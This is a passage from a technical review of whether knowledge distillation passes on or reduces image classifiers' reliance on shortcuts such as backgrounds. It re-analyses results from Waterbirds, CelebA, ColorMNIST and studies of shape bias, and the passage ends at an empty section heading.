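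The teacher's training seems to matter more than its size. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, preferred shape more than any other network they tested. With the texture removed from the background, it chose shape almost every time. This network would be an interesting teacher for a ResNet-18 because it is also convolutional and its training doesn't need repainted images. It would first need a classifier on top to produce soft labels, and that classifier might well use shape less than the underlying features do.

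### Why a higher shape bias does not show less use of the background

None of these experiments tested whether the shape-biased students rely less on the background. The cue-conflict images are unsuitable for that test because they contain no background, such as a lake or forest, that could suggest the wrong class.

The training of the two shape-biased convolutional teachers gives no strong reason to expect less use of the background either. When style transfer repaints a photograph of a duck on a lake, the water loses its texture, but the shoreline and reeds keep their outlines and still predict "duck" as well as before. N-ImageNet also preserves these outlines, because the event camera records the edges of the whole photograph. A teacher that can't rely on texture might use the duck's outline more, but it might also use the reeds more. Both are uses of shape, and either could pass to the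 student through soft labels.

A preference for shape over texture also differs from a need for shape. Kihara and colleagues accept this distinction, which they take from Burgert and colleagues, and describe their own result as a shift in preference. The two can differ widely, as their other networks show. A ResNet-34 trained to resist adversarial images had the highest shape bias, 0.572, but recognised only 21.3% of sketches, fewer than the hard-label student. The network trained on ordinary and stylised images recognised the most sketches, 30.8%. But when Kihara and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and rearranged the pieces, its accuracy fell about as much as the hard-label student's, so it apparently depended no more than that student on the overall arrangement of the picture.

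The event students were more sensitive to rearrangement. In the longer training runs, accuracy on photographs shuffled at the paper's grid setting of 4 was 37.5% for the event student and 53.8% for the hard-label student. This is good evidence that the event student needs large-scale structure. But shuffling breaks up a shoreline in the background as well as the duck in front of it, so the test doesn't show which of the two the student was using.

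It is unclear how much of the higher score for students of a stylised teacher reflects shape. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?* (2023) questions whether a network that withstands style transfer has stopped using texture as a shortcut. This concern applies to the experiment by Ojha and colleagues because style transfer produced both the teacher's training images and the test images. The student may have learned to ignore the kind of change that style transfer makes without relying much more on shape. The network trained directly on stylised images was highly accurate on sketches, which suggests that direct training does more than teach a network to ignore such changes. Ojha and colleagues didn't test the stylised teacher's students on sketches.

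Another flaw in the images is that the supposed texture sometimes includes recognisable outlines from the picture that supplied it, as examples from Kim and colleagues show. If an image combines the shape of a cat with a texture taken from clocks, and parts of a clock face are still visible, a network that classifies the image as a clock may be using shape, but the formula counts its answer as texture.

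*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024) proposes a definition that suggests a more direct test. It treats a student as a good stand-in for its teacher if both models' outputs are unaffected by the same changes to the factors that make up an image. For backgrounds, the test would make the same background swap for the teacher, the distilled student and the hard-label student, and compare which models' answers change together. The colour experiment already does this with recolouring instead of background swaps.

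## Background reliance when the teacher ignores the shortcut

A student can still rely on the background when its teacher is debiased, if the student's training images contain the shortcut. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, distilled a debiased ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds to measure how much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student.

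### A debiased teacher on Waterbirds

Lee and Lee trained the teacher with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise the loss on the worst group. Group DRO needs a background label for every training image. The students started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained on the usual Waterbirds images. The distillation temperature was 4, and each student's score is an average over three runs.

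| Network | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) | Group DRO | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Hard labels | 75.0% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Plain distillation, α = 0.5 | 87.9% | 67.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Plain distillation, α = 1 | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Just Train Twice, no teacher | 86.7% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Group DRO, no teacher | 87.0% | 81.1% |

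Just Train Twice, or JTT, first trains an ordinary network and then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first misclassified. It uses background labels only to tune its settings.

Lee and Lee conclude that plain distillation often produces a biased student even when the teacher is debiased. At α = 0.5, their distilled student is 22.9 points below its teacher and 13.2 points below the ResNet-18 debiased directly with group DRO. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between distillation and direct debiasing, and it makes α = 0.5 look like a poor choice.

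The distilled students, though, had higher worst-group accuracy than the hard-label student, by 34.1 points at α = 0.5 and 51.1 points at α = 1, which closed 60% and 90% of the gap to the teacher. At α = 1, the distilled student also beat both directly debiased students. The same table therefore supports both Lee and Lee's warning and the claim that distillation reduces shortcut reliance, because the two have different baselines.

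The distillation weight mattered just as much on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Worst-group accuracy was 44.1% with hard labels, 62.0% at α = 0.5 and 84.4% at α = 1. Group DRO without a teacher did slightly better there, at 86.4%.

Later work has mostly compared students with their teachers or with directly debiased students. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested eight debiasing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Students often relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when they were much smaller. Adding distillation to a student that already trained with a debiasing method changed its accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, measured on images or sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

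These averages combine images with text, and some are hard to reconcile. The average student was 5.1 points below its teacher on ordinary test data and 7.3 below on the harder data. The gap between ordinary and harder data should therefore be 2.2 points wider for students than for teachers, but Cheng and colleagues report 12.7. This makes the direction of the result more reliable than its size. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found an effect in much the same direction with groups of ten teachers. Students of debiased teachers had significantly better worst-group accuracy than students of ordinary ones, but did not match their teachers.

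### Separating background reliance from general accuracy

Lee and Lee do not report each group's accuracy for the plainly distilled students, but their other results help show whether the gain went beyond a general improvement in accuracy.

Lee and Lee appear to have swapped both the birds and the backgrounds in their group names. They list 3,498 training images as waterbirds on water and 56 as landbirds on water, but *Mind the GAP* lists these groups in the original dataset as landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. Their averages support this. Weighted by the number of test images, the hard-label student's four group accuracies average 75.0% with the corrected names, exactly as reported, but 67.2% with the names as printed.

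With the names corrected, the hard-label student classified 98.2% of landbirds correctly on land and 58.0% on water. For waterbirds, it scored 94.4% on water and 33.8% on land. The wrong background lowered its accuracy by 40.2 points for landbirds and 60.6 for waterbirds. The student distilled at α = 1 scored at least 84.9% on every group, so the wrong background can have lowered its accuracy by at most 15.1 points for either kind of bird. At α = 0.5, the drop can be at most 32.1 points, still smaller than both of the hard-label student's drops.

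At α = 1, the distilled student was much better than the hard-label student on misleading backgrounds but slightly worse on the most common helpful one. Its average of 88.6% means it scored at most about 95% on landbirds on land, where the hard-label student scored 98.2%. One would expect this pattern if the distilled student relied less on the background. A general fall in errors could also make the loss smaller, but it would not produce this pattern.

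### Why hard labels bring the shortcut back

At temperature 1, the two parts of the distillation loss are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) · hard label + α · teacher's probabilities

The effect of α is easiest to see in the earlier example with two waterbirds over water, whose evidence from shape and background is (1, 1) and (2, 1). The teacher uses only shape and gives them scores of 2 and 4, or probabilities of 0.881 and 0.982. At α = 0.5 the mixed targets are 0.940 and 0.991, which correspond to scores of 2.76 and 4.70. The student then needs

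w_s + w_b = 2.76
2w_s + w_b = 4.70

The solution is w_s = 1.94 and w_b = 0.81, so the student uses the background even though the teacher does not.

| Distillation weight | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Score for a waterbird on land, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00, correct |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 1.13, correct |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 2.52 | −0.61, wrong |

The hard label pushes the student to be more confident than the teacher, and it raises both scores roughly equally, by about log(1/α). The background is equally strong in both images, so the student can gain most of this extra confidence by giving the background more weight. At α = 1, exceeding the teacher's confidence doesn't lower the loss.

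Waterbirds contains counterexamples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, which discourage the student from relying on the background. But only about one image in twenty is a counterexample, and in the others the background helps the student fit the hard label. The same reasoning probably explains much of the difference between the α = 0.5 and α = 1 students in Lee and Lee.

The temperature may have made the difference larger. Lee and Lee's formula omits the factor T², which normally keeps the influence of the soft labels steady as the temperature rises. If their code also omitted it, the soft labels at temperature 4 had only about a sixteenth of the intended influence, and the student with nominally equal weights (α = 0.5) learned mainly from hard labels.

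Dropping the hard labels raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.9% to 88.6%. On CelebA, it lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 93.7% but raised worst-group accuracy by 22.4 points. Someone who tuned α for average accuracy on CelebA would therefore choose the student that relies more on the shortcut. Lee and Lee tried only these two distillation weights, so it isn't known whether a small share of hard labels, such as a tenth, would do much harm.

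### How reliable the hard-label baseline is

The hard-label student's 33.8% may be too low for a fair comparison. Lee and Lee appear to have tried weight decays (penalties on large weights) of 1 and 0.1 for networks trained without a teacher, but 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for distilled students. Strong weight decay may have hurt the hard-label student. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a change that included strong weight decay sharply lowered an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy.

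Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with standard settings, reached 60%. If a hard-label ResNet-18 with lighter weight decay did the same, distillation would add about 8 points at α = 0.5, a modest reduction in shortcut reliance, and about 25 at α = 1, which would still be a large one. The comparison between the two distillation weights is more reliable because both students had the same range of settings.

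The baseline was also sensitive to a small change in architecture. Lee and Lee's method, described below, adds three convolutional layers and a wider last layer to the student, so they gave the other students the same additions to keep the sizes equal. Without the additions, the hard-label student's worst-group accuracy was 18.6%, while the student distilled at α = 1 scored 84.7%, almost the same as with them. Distillation therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 51 points with the additions and 66 without them.

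The choice of teacher also mattered. Lee and Lee repeated the experiment with a teacher debiased by JTT, whose worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, 4.8 points below the original teacher's 90.8%. The student at α = 1 then scored 73.6%, which was 11.3 points lower than with the original teacher and also below the 80.5% of a student trained with JTT directly.

Lee and Lee's own method also did badly with the JTT teacher. They suspect overfitting, because the teacher classified every training image correctly. Overfitting could harm plain distillation too. A teacher that is almost certain about every training image gives soft labels that closely resemble hard ones, even if it uses shape well on new images. Checking the teachers' confidence on the training images would be a simple way to test this explanation, but Lee and Lee did not report it.

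### Reusing the teacher's last layer

Lee and Lee's remedy, DeTT, copies the teacher's last layer, which turns the network's final features into class scores, into the student and keeps it fixed. Earlier work found that retraining the last layer alone can remove much of a classifier's dependence on a shortcut, so Lee and Lee reasoned that a debiased teacher's last layer was worth keeping.

The rest of the student learns to reproduce the teacher's final features. If φ_S(x) and φ_T(x) are the student's and teacher's features for image x, the student minimises the average of

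w(x) · ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖²

Here Π is the projector, the three added convolutional layers that convert the student's features to the width the teacher's last layer expects. The weight w(x) is larger for images on which the shortcut is likely to fail. To find these images, Lee and Lee trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and selected the ones it misclassified. They weighted these by a factor of 50. The method uses hard labels only for this selection.

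DeTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 84.9% for plain distillation at α = 1. The table gives accuracy by group, with the names corrected. "Last layer only" is SimKD, an existing method that copies the last layer and matches the features but does not reweight the images.

| Network | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Loss from wrong background (landbirds, waterbirds) |
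|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.4% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 2.6, 0.7 |
| Hard-label student | 98.2% | 58.0% | 94.4% | 33.8% | 40.2, 60.6 |
| Last layer only | 89.4% | 71.4% | 92.1% | 84.6% | 18.0, 7.5 |
| DeTT | 92.6% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 4.3, 1.2 |

The student with the copied layer but no reweighting scored only 71.4% on its worst group, well below plain distillation at α = 1. Adding reweighting to plain distillation, without the copied layer, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.9% to 86.3%. This is only 1.2 points below DeTT, and both scores varied by about that much between runs. On Waterbirds, training on soft labels alone therefore gave most of the benefit.

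DeTT's worst-group accuracy also depends on the reweighting factor. It was 76.6% with a factor of 5 and 84.7% with a factor of 20. Finding a good value requires some validation images with labelled backgrounds, so the method still depends on knowing what the shortcut is. The projector also stays in the finished student, which may be a drawback on a device with little computing power.

### Distilling on images without the shortcut

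If the correlation in the student's images is the problem, training it on other images should reduce its reliance on backgrounds. Lee and Lee tested this by training the DeTT student to match the teacher's features on ImageNet photographs instead of Waterbirds. They used no labels or reweighting, but the student kept the teacher's last layer, so it could still classify waterbirds and landbirds.

This student scored 85.0% on landbirds on land, 82.1% on landbirds on water, 91.1% on waterbirds on water and 90.4% on waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy of 82.1% was lower than DeTT's, but its accuracy fell by only 2.9 points for landbirds and 0.7 for waterbirds when the background was wrong. The teacher's accuracy fell by almost the same amounts. The student seems to have been worse than its teacher at recognising landbirds in general, without relying more on the background, which a ranking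 by worst-group accuracy alone would not show.

Ojha and colleagues also distilled on images without a shortcut, in the digit experiment they used to compare decision boundaries. The teacher was trained on digits with coloured and photographic backgrounds, but the students were trained only on plain digits. Teacher and students had the same small convolutional architecture, and soft labels made up nine tenths of the distillation loss. The students' accuracies show how much the closer match to the teacher's boundary helped.

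| Test images | Hard-label student | Distilled student | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 99.1% | 98.9% | none |
| Coloured backgrounds | 72.9% | 91.8% | 70% |
| Photographic backgrounds | 56.1% | 67.9% | 27% |

Accuracy on plain digits fell slightly, so the gain did not come from better digit recognition. It was also large compared with the variation between the two runs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher had learned to use a cue that stays the same across backgrounds, such as shape, and that the student learned it through distillation. That is plausible, but they did not test which cue the student used.

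The experiment shows that a student can become less sensitive to backgrounds it has never seen. It doesn't show that distillation removes a background shortcut, because the students' training images had no background that could predict the digit. The experiment also had no control student distilled from a teacher trained only on plain digits. The colour experiment on ImageNet included such a control, and most of the gain there came from the teacher's special training, but soft labels alone might help more with digits.

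Ojha and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs from four collections that share five object categories. The teacher trained on all four collections and the students on three. On Caltech 101, the collection left out of the students' training, distillation raised accuracy from 54.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on the other three changed by less than 1.3 points. But the collections differ in much more than their backgrounds, so this is only indirect evidence about background reliance.

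### A shortcut the teacher has never seen

A teacher can also ignore a shortcut because its training data never contained it. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* used ordinary ImageNet classifiers as teachers and trained students on a small part of the teachers' task, telling apart five wading birds such as flamingos and spoonbills. The researchers added a handwritten digit to one corner of the images, using a different digit for each bird in the students' training images and random digits in the test images. The teachers, which had not trained on these altered images, classified at least 97% of the test images correctly, so they did not need debiasing.

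The digits appeared in 0%, 50% or 100% of the training and test images. "Output only" in the table is plain distillation without hard labels. The other methods also align the student's internal layers with the teacher's. Attention transfer matches maps of where the layers respond most strongly, VID increases the information the student's layers share with the teacher's, and VKD matches normalised features through a constrained linear map. SubDistill matches only the part of each layer that matters for the five birds.

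| Teacher → student | Images with digits | Teacher | Output only | Attention transfer | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → smaller ResNet-18 | 0% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| | 50% | 97.6% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 97.2% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
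| | 50% | 98.0% | 62.7% | 63.3% | 67.1% | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 98.4% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| | 50% | 99.6% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 58.3% |

A student that guessed at random, or that used only the digit, would score 20%. When every training image contained a digit, the transformer student trained with plain distillation scored 24.0%, and those trained with the three older layer-matching methods did little better. The researchers replaced the digit or covered other parts of the image and found that the ResNet student trained with plain distillation relied mainly on the digit.

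The scores at 50% also understate the loss of accuracy on images with digits, because half of the test images had none. If the MobileNetV4 student trained by plain distillation still classified 90.0% of the images without digits correctly, as it did when no training image had a digit, its overall score of 62.7% would imply about 35% accuracy on the images with digits.

Hard labels can't have caused these failures, since plain distillation did not use any. A more likely cause is that at 100%, the digit and the bird always changed together, so a student could largely match the teacher's outputs by using the digit. In Waterbirds, by contrast, 5% of the training images break the shortcut. Lee and Lee's students also started with features learned from ImageNet, whereas the wading-bird students apparently started from random weights. A digit in a fixed corner is probably much easier to learn from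 scratch than the difference between a crane and a limpkin.

SubDistill was much more robust, but its accuracy also fell, to 66.9% and 58.3% for the two larger teachers when every image had a digit. The researchers used validation images with random digits to tune the layer-matching methods and decide when to stop training. These images already break the shortcut, and a real project might not have them. The researchers had also helped to develop SubDistill, so an independent comparison would be useful.

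The experiment shows that a student may rely on a shortcut that its teacher ignores. Because it didn't include a student trained on hard labels, it can't show whether plain distillation reduced reliance on the digit, increased it or made no difference. A hard-label student trained with digits in every image might also score close to 20%, in which case the ResNet student's 45.6% would be an improvement.

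## Background reliance when the teacher has learned the shortcut

Most teachers are large networks trained on the same images as the student, so the shortcut is present when each is trained. Distillation can then reduce the student's reliance on the shortcut only if the teacher relies on it less than the student would if trained alone, and if some of that advantage passes to the student. There is fairly good evidence that larger networks rely less on shortcuts, but little evidence that distillation passes this on to their students.

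### Larger networks and backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were better at exploiting backgrounds and also withstood a change of background better. A more accurate network may do both because it extracts more evidence from every part of a picture. Suppose the bird adds 2 to a small network's score for "duck" and the water adds 1.5, while in a larger network they add 5 and 2. Given only the water, the larger network is more confident that the picture shows a duck. If a forest replaces the water and lowers each network's score by as much as the water raised it, the larger network's score is still 3, compared with 0.5 for the small one.

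*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* later reported similar results on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 65.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 54.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender rather than background, the two networks scored 37.5% and 32.3%. The larger network therefore has an advantage to pass on, but a student that copied it perfectly would also misclassify about a third of the worst group on Waterbirds and well over half on CelebA.

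### Waterbirds scores for students of ordinary teachers

The most relevant comparison in the same study is between a student trained on hard labels and one distilled from ordinary teachers. The distilled students learned from the averaged probabilities of ten ResNet-50s at temperature 4, with a distillation weight of 1, which means they used no hard labels. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, and each score is an average over three runs.

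| Student | Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hard labels | 83.8% | 54.1% | 95.5% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Ten ordinary teachers | 79.2% | 46.4% | 95.5% | 28.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Hard labels | 85.7% | 65.6% | 95.4% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ten ordinary teachers | 83.5% | 63.7% | 95.6% | 35.3% |

Distillation lowered the ResNet-18 student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.7 points compared with training on hard labels. Scores varied by only two or three points between runs, so this is unlikely to be chance. The distilled student also did much worse than its teachers. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if distillation reduced shortcut reliance. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.5 points while average accuracy stayed the same. For the ResNet-50 students, the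 differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The fall on Waterbirds probably reflects greater use of the background, not just a bias towards "landbird". The paper doesn't give accuracy by group for these distilled students, but the averages allow an estimate. Waterbirds on land make up 642 of the 5,794 test images, so a fall of 7.7 points in that group would lower the average by only 0.9 points, and the average fell by 4.6. If accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds did not change, accuracy on landbirds over water must have fallen from 74% to about 64%, whereas a bias towards "landbird" would have raised it.

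The comparison is fairer than many because the researchers used one set of training settings throughout. However, the distilled student may not have trained for long enough, since matching soft labels may take longer than fitting hard ones, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can rise a lot with more training. Training both students for longer would show whether the distilled one catches up.

The result might also differ with a single teacher. Averaging is unlikely to be the whole problem, since a student that learned from one randomly chosen teacher at a time did even worse, at 39.6%. The paper attributes some of that loss to the switching itself. A third method, designed to find a compromise when the teachers disagree, gave 46.9%. None of the work cited here reports a BG-Gap for both a hard-label student and a student plainly distilled from an ordinary classifier, so the same comparison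 can't be made on the Backgrounds Challenge.

### Changing only the teachers' last layer

The ensemble study also debiased the teachers in a way that helps show what the soft labels transmit. The researchers trained ResNet-50s in the usual way, then retrained only the last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers still produced the features they had learned from the original data. With ten such teachers, the ResNet-18 student's worst-group accuracy was 82.9% instead of 46.4%.

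The student's images, architecture and training settings were the same in both cases, so the 36.5-point difference came almost entirely from how the teachers' last layers weighted their features. This is good evidence that soft labels pass on a teacher's use of a shortcut. It also shows that softer labels do not produce an improvement by themselves, because both sets of teachers supplied soft labels.

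In a version with five debiased teachers, the distilled student did better than the hard-label student on both misleading combinations, by 28.0 points for waterbirds on land and 13.4 points for landbirds on water. Retraining on balanced groups also equalizes the class sizes, which could by itself make a teacher more likely to predict "waterbird". But that would have helped only on waterbirds, so it can't explain the improvement.

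In the next experiment, students learned from groups of five teachers that mixed ordinary and debiased ones. The students' worst-group accuracy rose with the number of debiased teachers. With only one or two debiased teachers, the usual ways of combining soft labels favored the biased majority. Adding one debiased teacher to an existing ensemble is therefore not a reliable way to reduce shortcut reliance.

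### When hard labels help

With an ordinary teacher, hard labels may reduce the student's reliance on the shortcut, because only the hard-label term in the loss penalizes the student for copying the teacher's mistakes. Hard labels can reintroduce the shortcut if the teacher has been debiased.

A teacher that has learned the shortcut might give "waterbird" a probability of only 0.30 for a training image of a waterbird on land. At temperature 1, the loss changes the student's score for "waterbird" in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. If the student's probability is also 0.30, the size of the correction depends on the distillation weight.

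| Distillation weight | Target for "waterbird" | Correction to the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, a student that has matched its teacher gets no further correction from this image, even though its answer is wrong, whereas a student trained on hard labels is still corrected. Only about one in twenty Waterbirds training images contradicts the shortcut, so losing part of the correction from them could matter a lot.

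How much it matters depends on how well the teacher has fitted its training images. If the teacher gives this bird a probability of 0.90 because it has memorised the picture, the student at 0.30 still receives a correction of 0.60 at a weight of 1, not far below the hard-label figure. The ensemble study doesn't report the teachers' confidence on these images, and it used only a weight of 1, so its result may be the worst case for ordinary teachers. It would be easy and useful to repeat the study with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because many practitioners keep some hard labels.

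### Amplified errors and rare classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference for the idea that students exaggerate their teachers' mistakes. According to *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022), Lukasik's group found that students amplify a teacher's errors on smaller subgroups. Their remedy adjusts how strongly the student follows the teacher's labels for different groups. The drop from 54.1% to 46.4% on Waterbirds looks like the same phenomenon, but the ensemble study notes that Lukasik's group measured errors by class.

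Poor accuracy on a rare class is a different problem from reliance on a misleading background. The Waterbirds training set contains 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. On those images, a rule that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%, because it would classify 95% of each class correctly, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero, where each group is a combination of class and background. A study could therefore find that distillation harms no class even though the student relies entirely on the background. It could also find harm to a rare class that is unrelated to a shortcut and occurs because the teacher saw too few examples of that class to learn it well.

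The distinction also matters for the remedies. Wang and colleagues replace the usual average loss with the loss on the worst class:

L = max over classes y of (1 / π_y) · E[η_y(x) · ℓ(y, f(x))]

Here π_y is the share of images in class y, η_y(x) is the probability that image x belongs to that class, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over images. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities in place of η_y(x). Wang and colleagues tried standard, class-balanced and worst-class objectives for both the teacher and the student, in all nine combinations. They report that their methods can produce students with better worst-class accuracy than the teacher.

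They also prove that, with the cross-entropy loss, the ideal classifier for the worst-class objective gives each class a probability proportional to

(λ_y / π_y) · η_y(x)

where λ_y is a constant for the class. The correction for "waterbird" is thus the same for every image, whatever the background. Suppose a classifier has learned only the background from Waterbirds. It gives any bird on land a 1.6% probability of being a waterbird and any bird on water 85.2%. Dividing by the class shares raises these to 5.0% and 95.0%, so it still calls every bird on land a landbird. Multiplying the odds of "waterbird" by more than about 62 would finally reverse that answer, but then the classifier would call every bird a waterbird.

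No constant can separate a waterbird on land from a landbird on land if the classifier ignores the bird. Training with a worst-class objective could still help indirectly, since a deep network can learn new features as the weights on its examples change. But a method for handling misleading backgrounds generally needs groups defined by background as well as class, as in group DRO.

### A fair student and a biased teacher

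The face experiment by Ojha and colleagues shows that a student can learn to classify gender less accurately for some races from its teacher, even when the student's own training images would not have produced that unevenness. They drew two training sets from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by gender and by seven racial categories. They chose the racial composition of the first set so that a network trained on it would classify gender about equally well for every race. The second set was meant to produce uneven accuracy. The teacher learned from the second set, and both students learned from the first.

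The distilled student became less fair because its accuracy improved less on the race where the teacher was weak than on other races. All three networks were ResNet-20s, and the hard-label student trained on the same images, so neither the distilled student's size nor its training images can explain the gap.

This result is a useful warning, but the experiment differs considerably from one with a background shortcut. The researchers varied how well the teacher knew the faces of each race, but did not add a cue that predicted gender. They also trained the teacher and students on different images, whereas teachers and students usually share training images. No student had a fair teacher, so some of the unevenness could have come from distillation itself. The ensemble study controls for this better because it changed only the teachers' last layers.

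Ojha and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to map which parts of an image the networks' outputs were sensitive to. For each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they checked whether the teacher's heat map was more like the distilled student's or the hard-label student's. It was more like the distilled student's clearly more than half the time, both for a ResNet-50 teacher with a ResNet-18 student and for a VGG-19 teacher with a VGG-11 student. When they compared two hard-label students trained from different random starts, each student's map was closer to the teacher's about half the time, as expected.

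They stress that the finding is about how similar the student's heat map is to the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's map is in the right place. If the teacher's map covers the lake behind a duck, the same tendency would move the student's map towards the lake. Anyone comparing the two should therefore check the teacher's map before counting greater similarity as an improvement, even if the teacher is a large, respected network.

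### When the correlation changes at test time

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, tested distillation on two kinds of change between training and test images. In what they call a diversity shift, the test images have a style absent from training, such as sketches when the student learned from photographs and paintings. In a correlation shift, a cue that predicted the label in training stops doing so or predicts the wrong label, which is what defines a shortcut.

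The datasets for diversity shift were PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. Those for correlation shift were CelebA-Blond, a set of face images where blond hair correlates with gender in training but not in the test, and ColorMNIST, a two-class set of coloured handwritten digits. In ColorMNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student was a ResNet-18.

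| Dataset | Type of shift | Teacher | Hard-label student | Distilled student | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 5.1 points |
| OfficeHome | Diversity | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 2.0 points |
| DomainNet | Diversity | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 3.1 points |
| CelebA-Blond | Correlation | 84.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 0.6 points |
| ColorMNIST | Correlation | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 points |

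Distillation helped on all five datasets, but the gains on the correlation shifts were small. On ColorMNIST, where guessing would score 50% and using only the colour would score 10%, all three networks relied almost entirely on colour. The gain of 1.9 points is not much larger than the variation between runs (about 1.2 points). In a separate experiment in the same paper, the hard-label student scored 10.2% and the distilled one 10.3%.

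The teacher's results may explain this. The ResNet-50 was between 4 and 7 points better than the hard-label ResNet-18 on the style changes, but less than one point better on the two correlation shifts. It had learned the same shortcut about as thoroughly as the smaller network, so even a student that copied it perfectly would have gained little on those shifts. The advantage of larger networks on Waterbirds evidently does not carry over to every shortcut.

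Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher trained by invariant risk minimisation, a method that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. This raised the ColorMNIST student's score only to 11.4%, which they take as a sign that the teacher's robustness limits the student's. The experiment is a weak test of that idea because the teacher still relied heavily on the shortcut, scoring only 26.6%, well below the level expected from guessing.

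One result, with a larger ResNeXt-50 teacher, is more encouraging. The distilled student scored 85.6% on CelebA-Blond, compared with 84.3% for the teacher and 83.9% for the hard-label student. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation may have suppressed some of the teacher's reliance on the shortcut. That is possible, but they report only overall accuracy for this result, and a student can gain 1.7 points over the hard-label student by getting better at classifying faces in general.

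### Whether soft labels help less under shift

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of soft labels shrinks sharply when the test distribution changes, and in one place they conclude that soft labels have the opposite of their usual effect. The accuracies above don't support the second conclusion, since the distilled student beat the hard-label student every time. The accuracies do suggest that soft labels help less when a correlation changes than when the style changes. Showing that the benefit shrinks under shift in general would also require knowing the gain on test images that resemble the training images.

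They offer an explanation based on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With S for the student's answer, T for the teacher's answer and Y for the correct label,

I(S; Y) = I(S; T) + I(S; Y | T) − I(S; T | Y)

The first term on the right measures how closely the student follows the teacher. The second measures what the student's answer adds about the label once the teacher's answer is known. The last measures what the student and teacher share that is unrelated to the label, such as reliance on the water.

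Suppose the two classes are equally common and the teacher uses only the background, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. If a student copies the teacher perfectly, I(S; T) is 1 bit, I(S; T | Y) is 0.29 bits, and I(S; Y | T) is zero because the student adds nothing of its own. Its answer therefore contains 0.71 bits of information about the label. If the test backgrounds are random, I(S; T | Y) rises to 1 bit and the information about the label falls to zero, which closer matching can't fix because the student already copies the teacher perfectly.

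The equation is an identity, so it holds whether or not distillation does harm, and it doesn't predict the size of each term. A student's answers can also be informative without being accurate. In ColorMNIST's test images, colour predicts the label well if its prediction is reversed, so a student that relied on colour would be wrong 90% of the time even though its answers carried information about the label.

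Zhang and colleagues report a more positive result for what they call worst-group accuracy, which improved with every distillation method they tested. But their groups are whole test environments, such as all the sketches, rather than combinations of class and shortcut, so the improvement doesn't show that the student uses a shortcut less. None of the 15 more elaborate methods they compared had a higher average over the five datasets than plain distillation.

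### The size of the student

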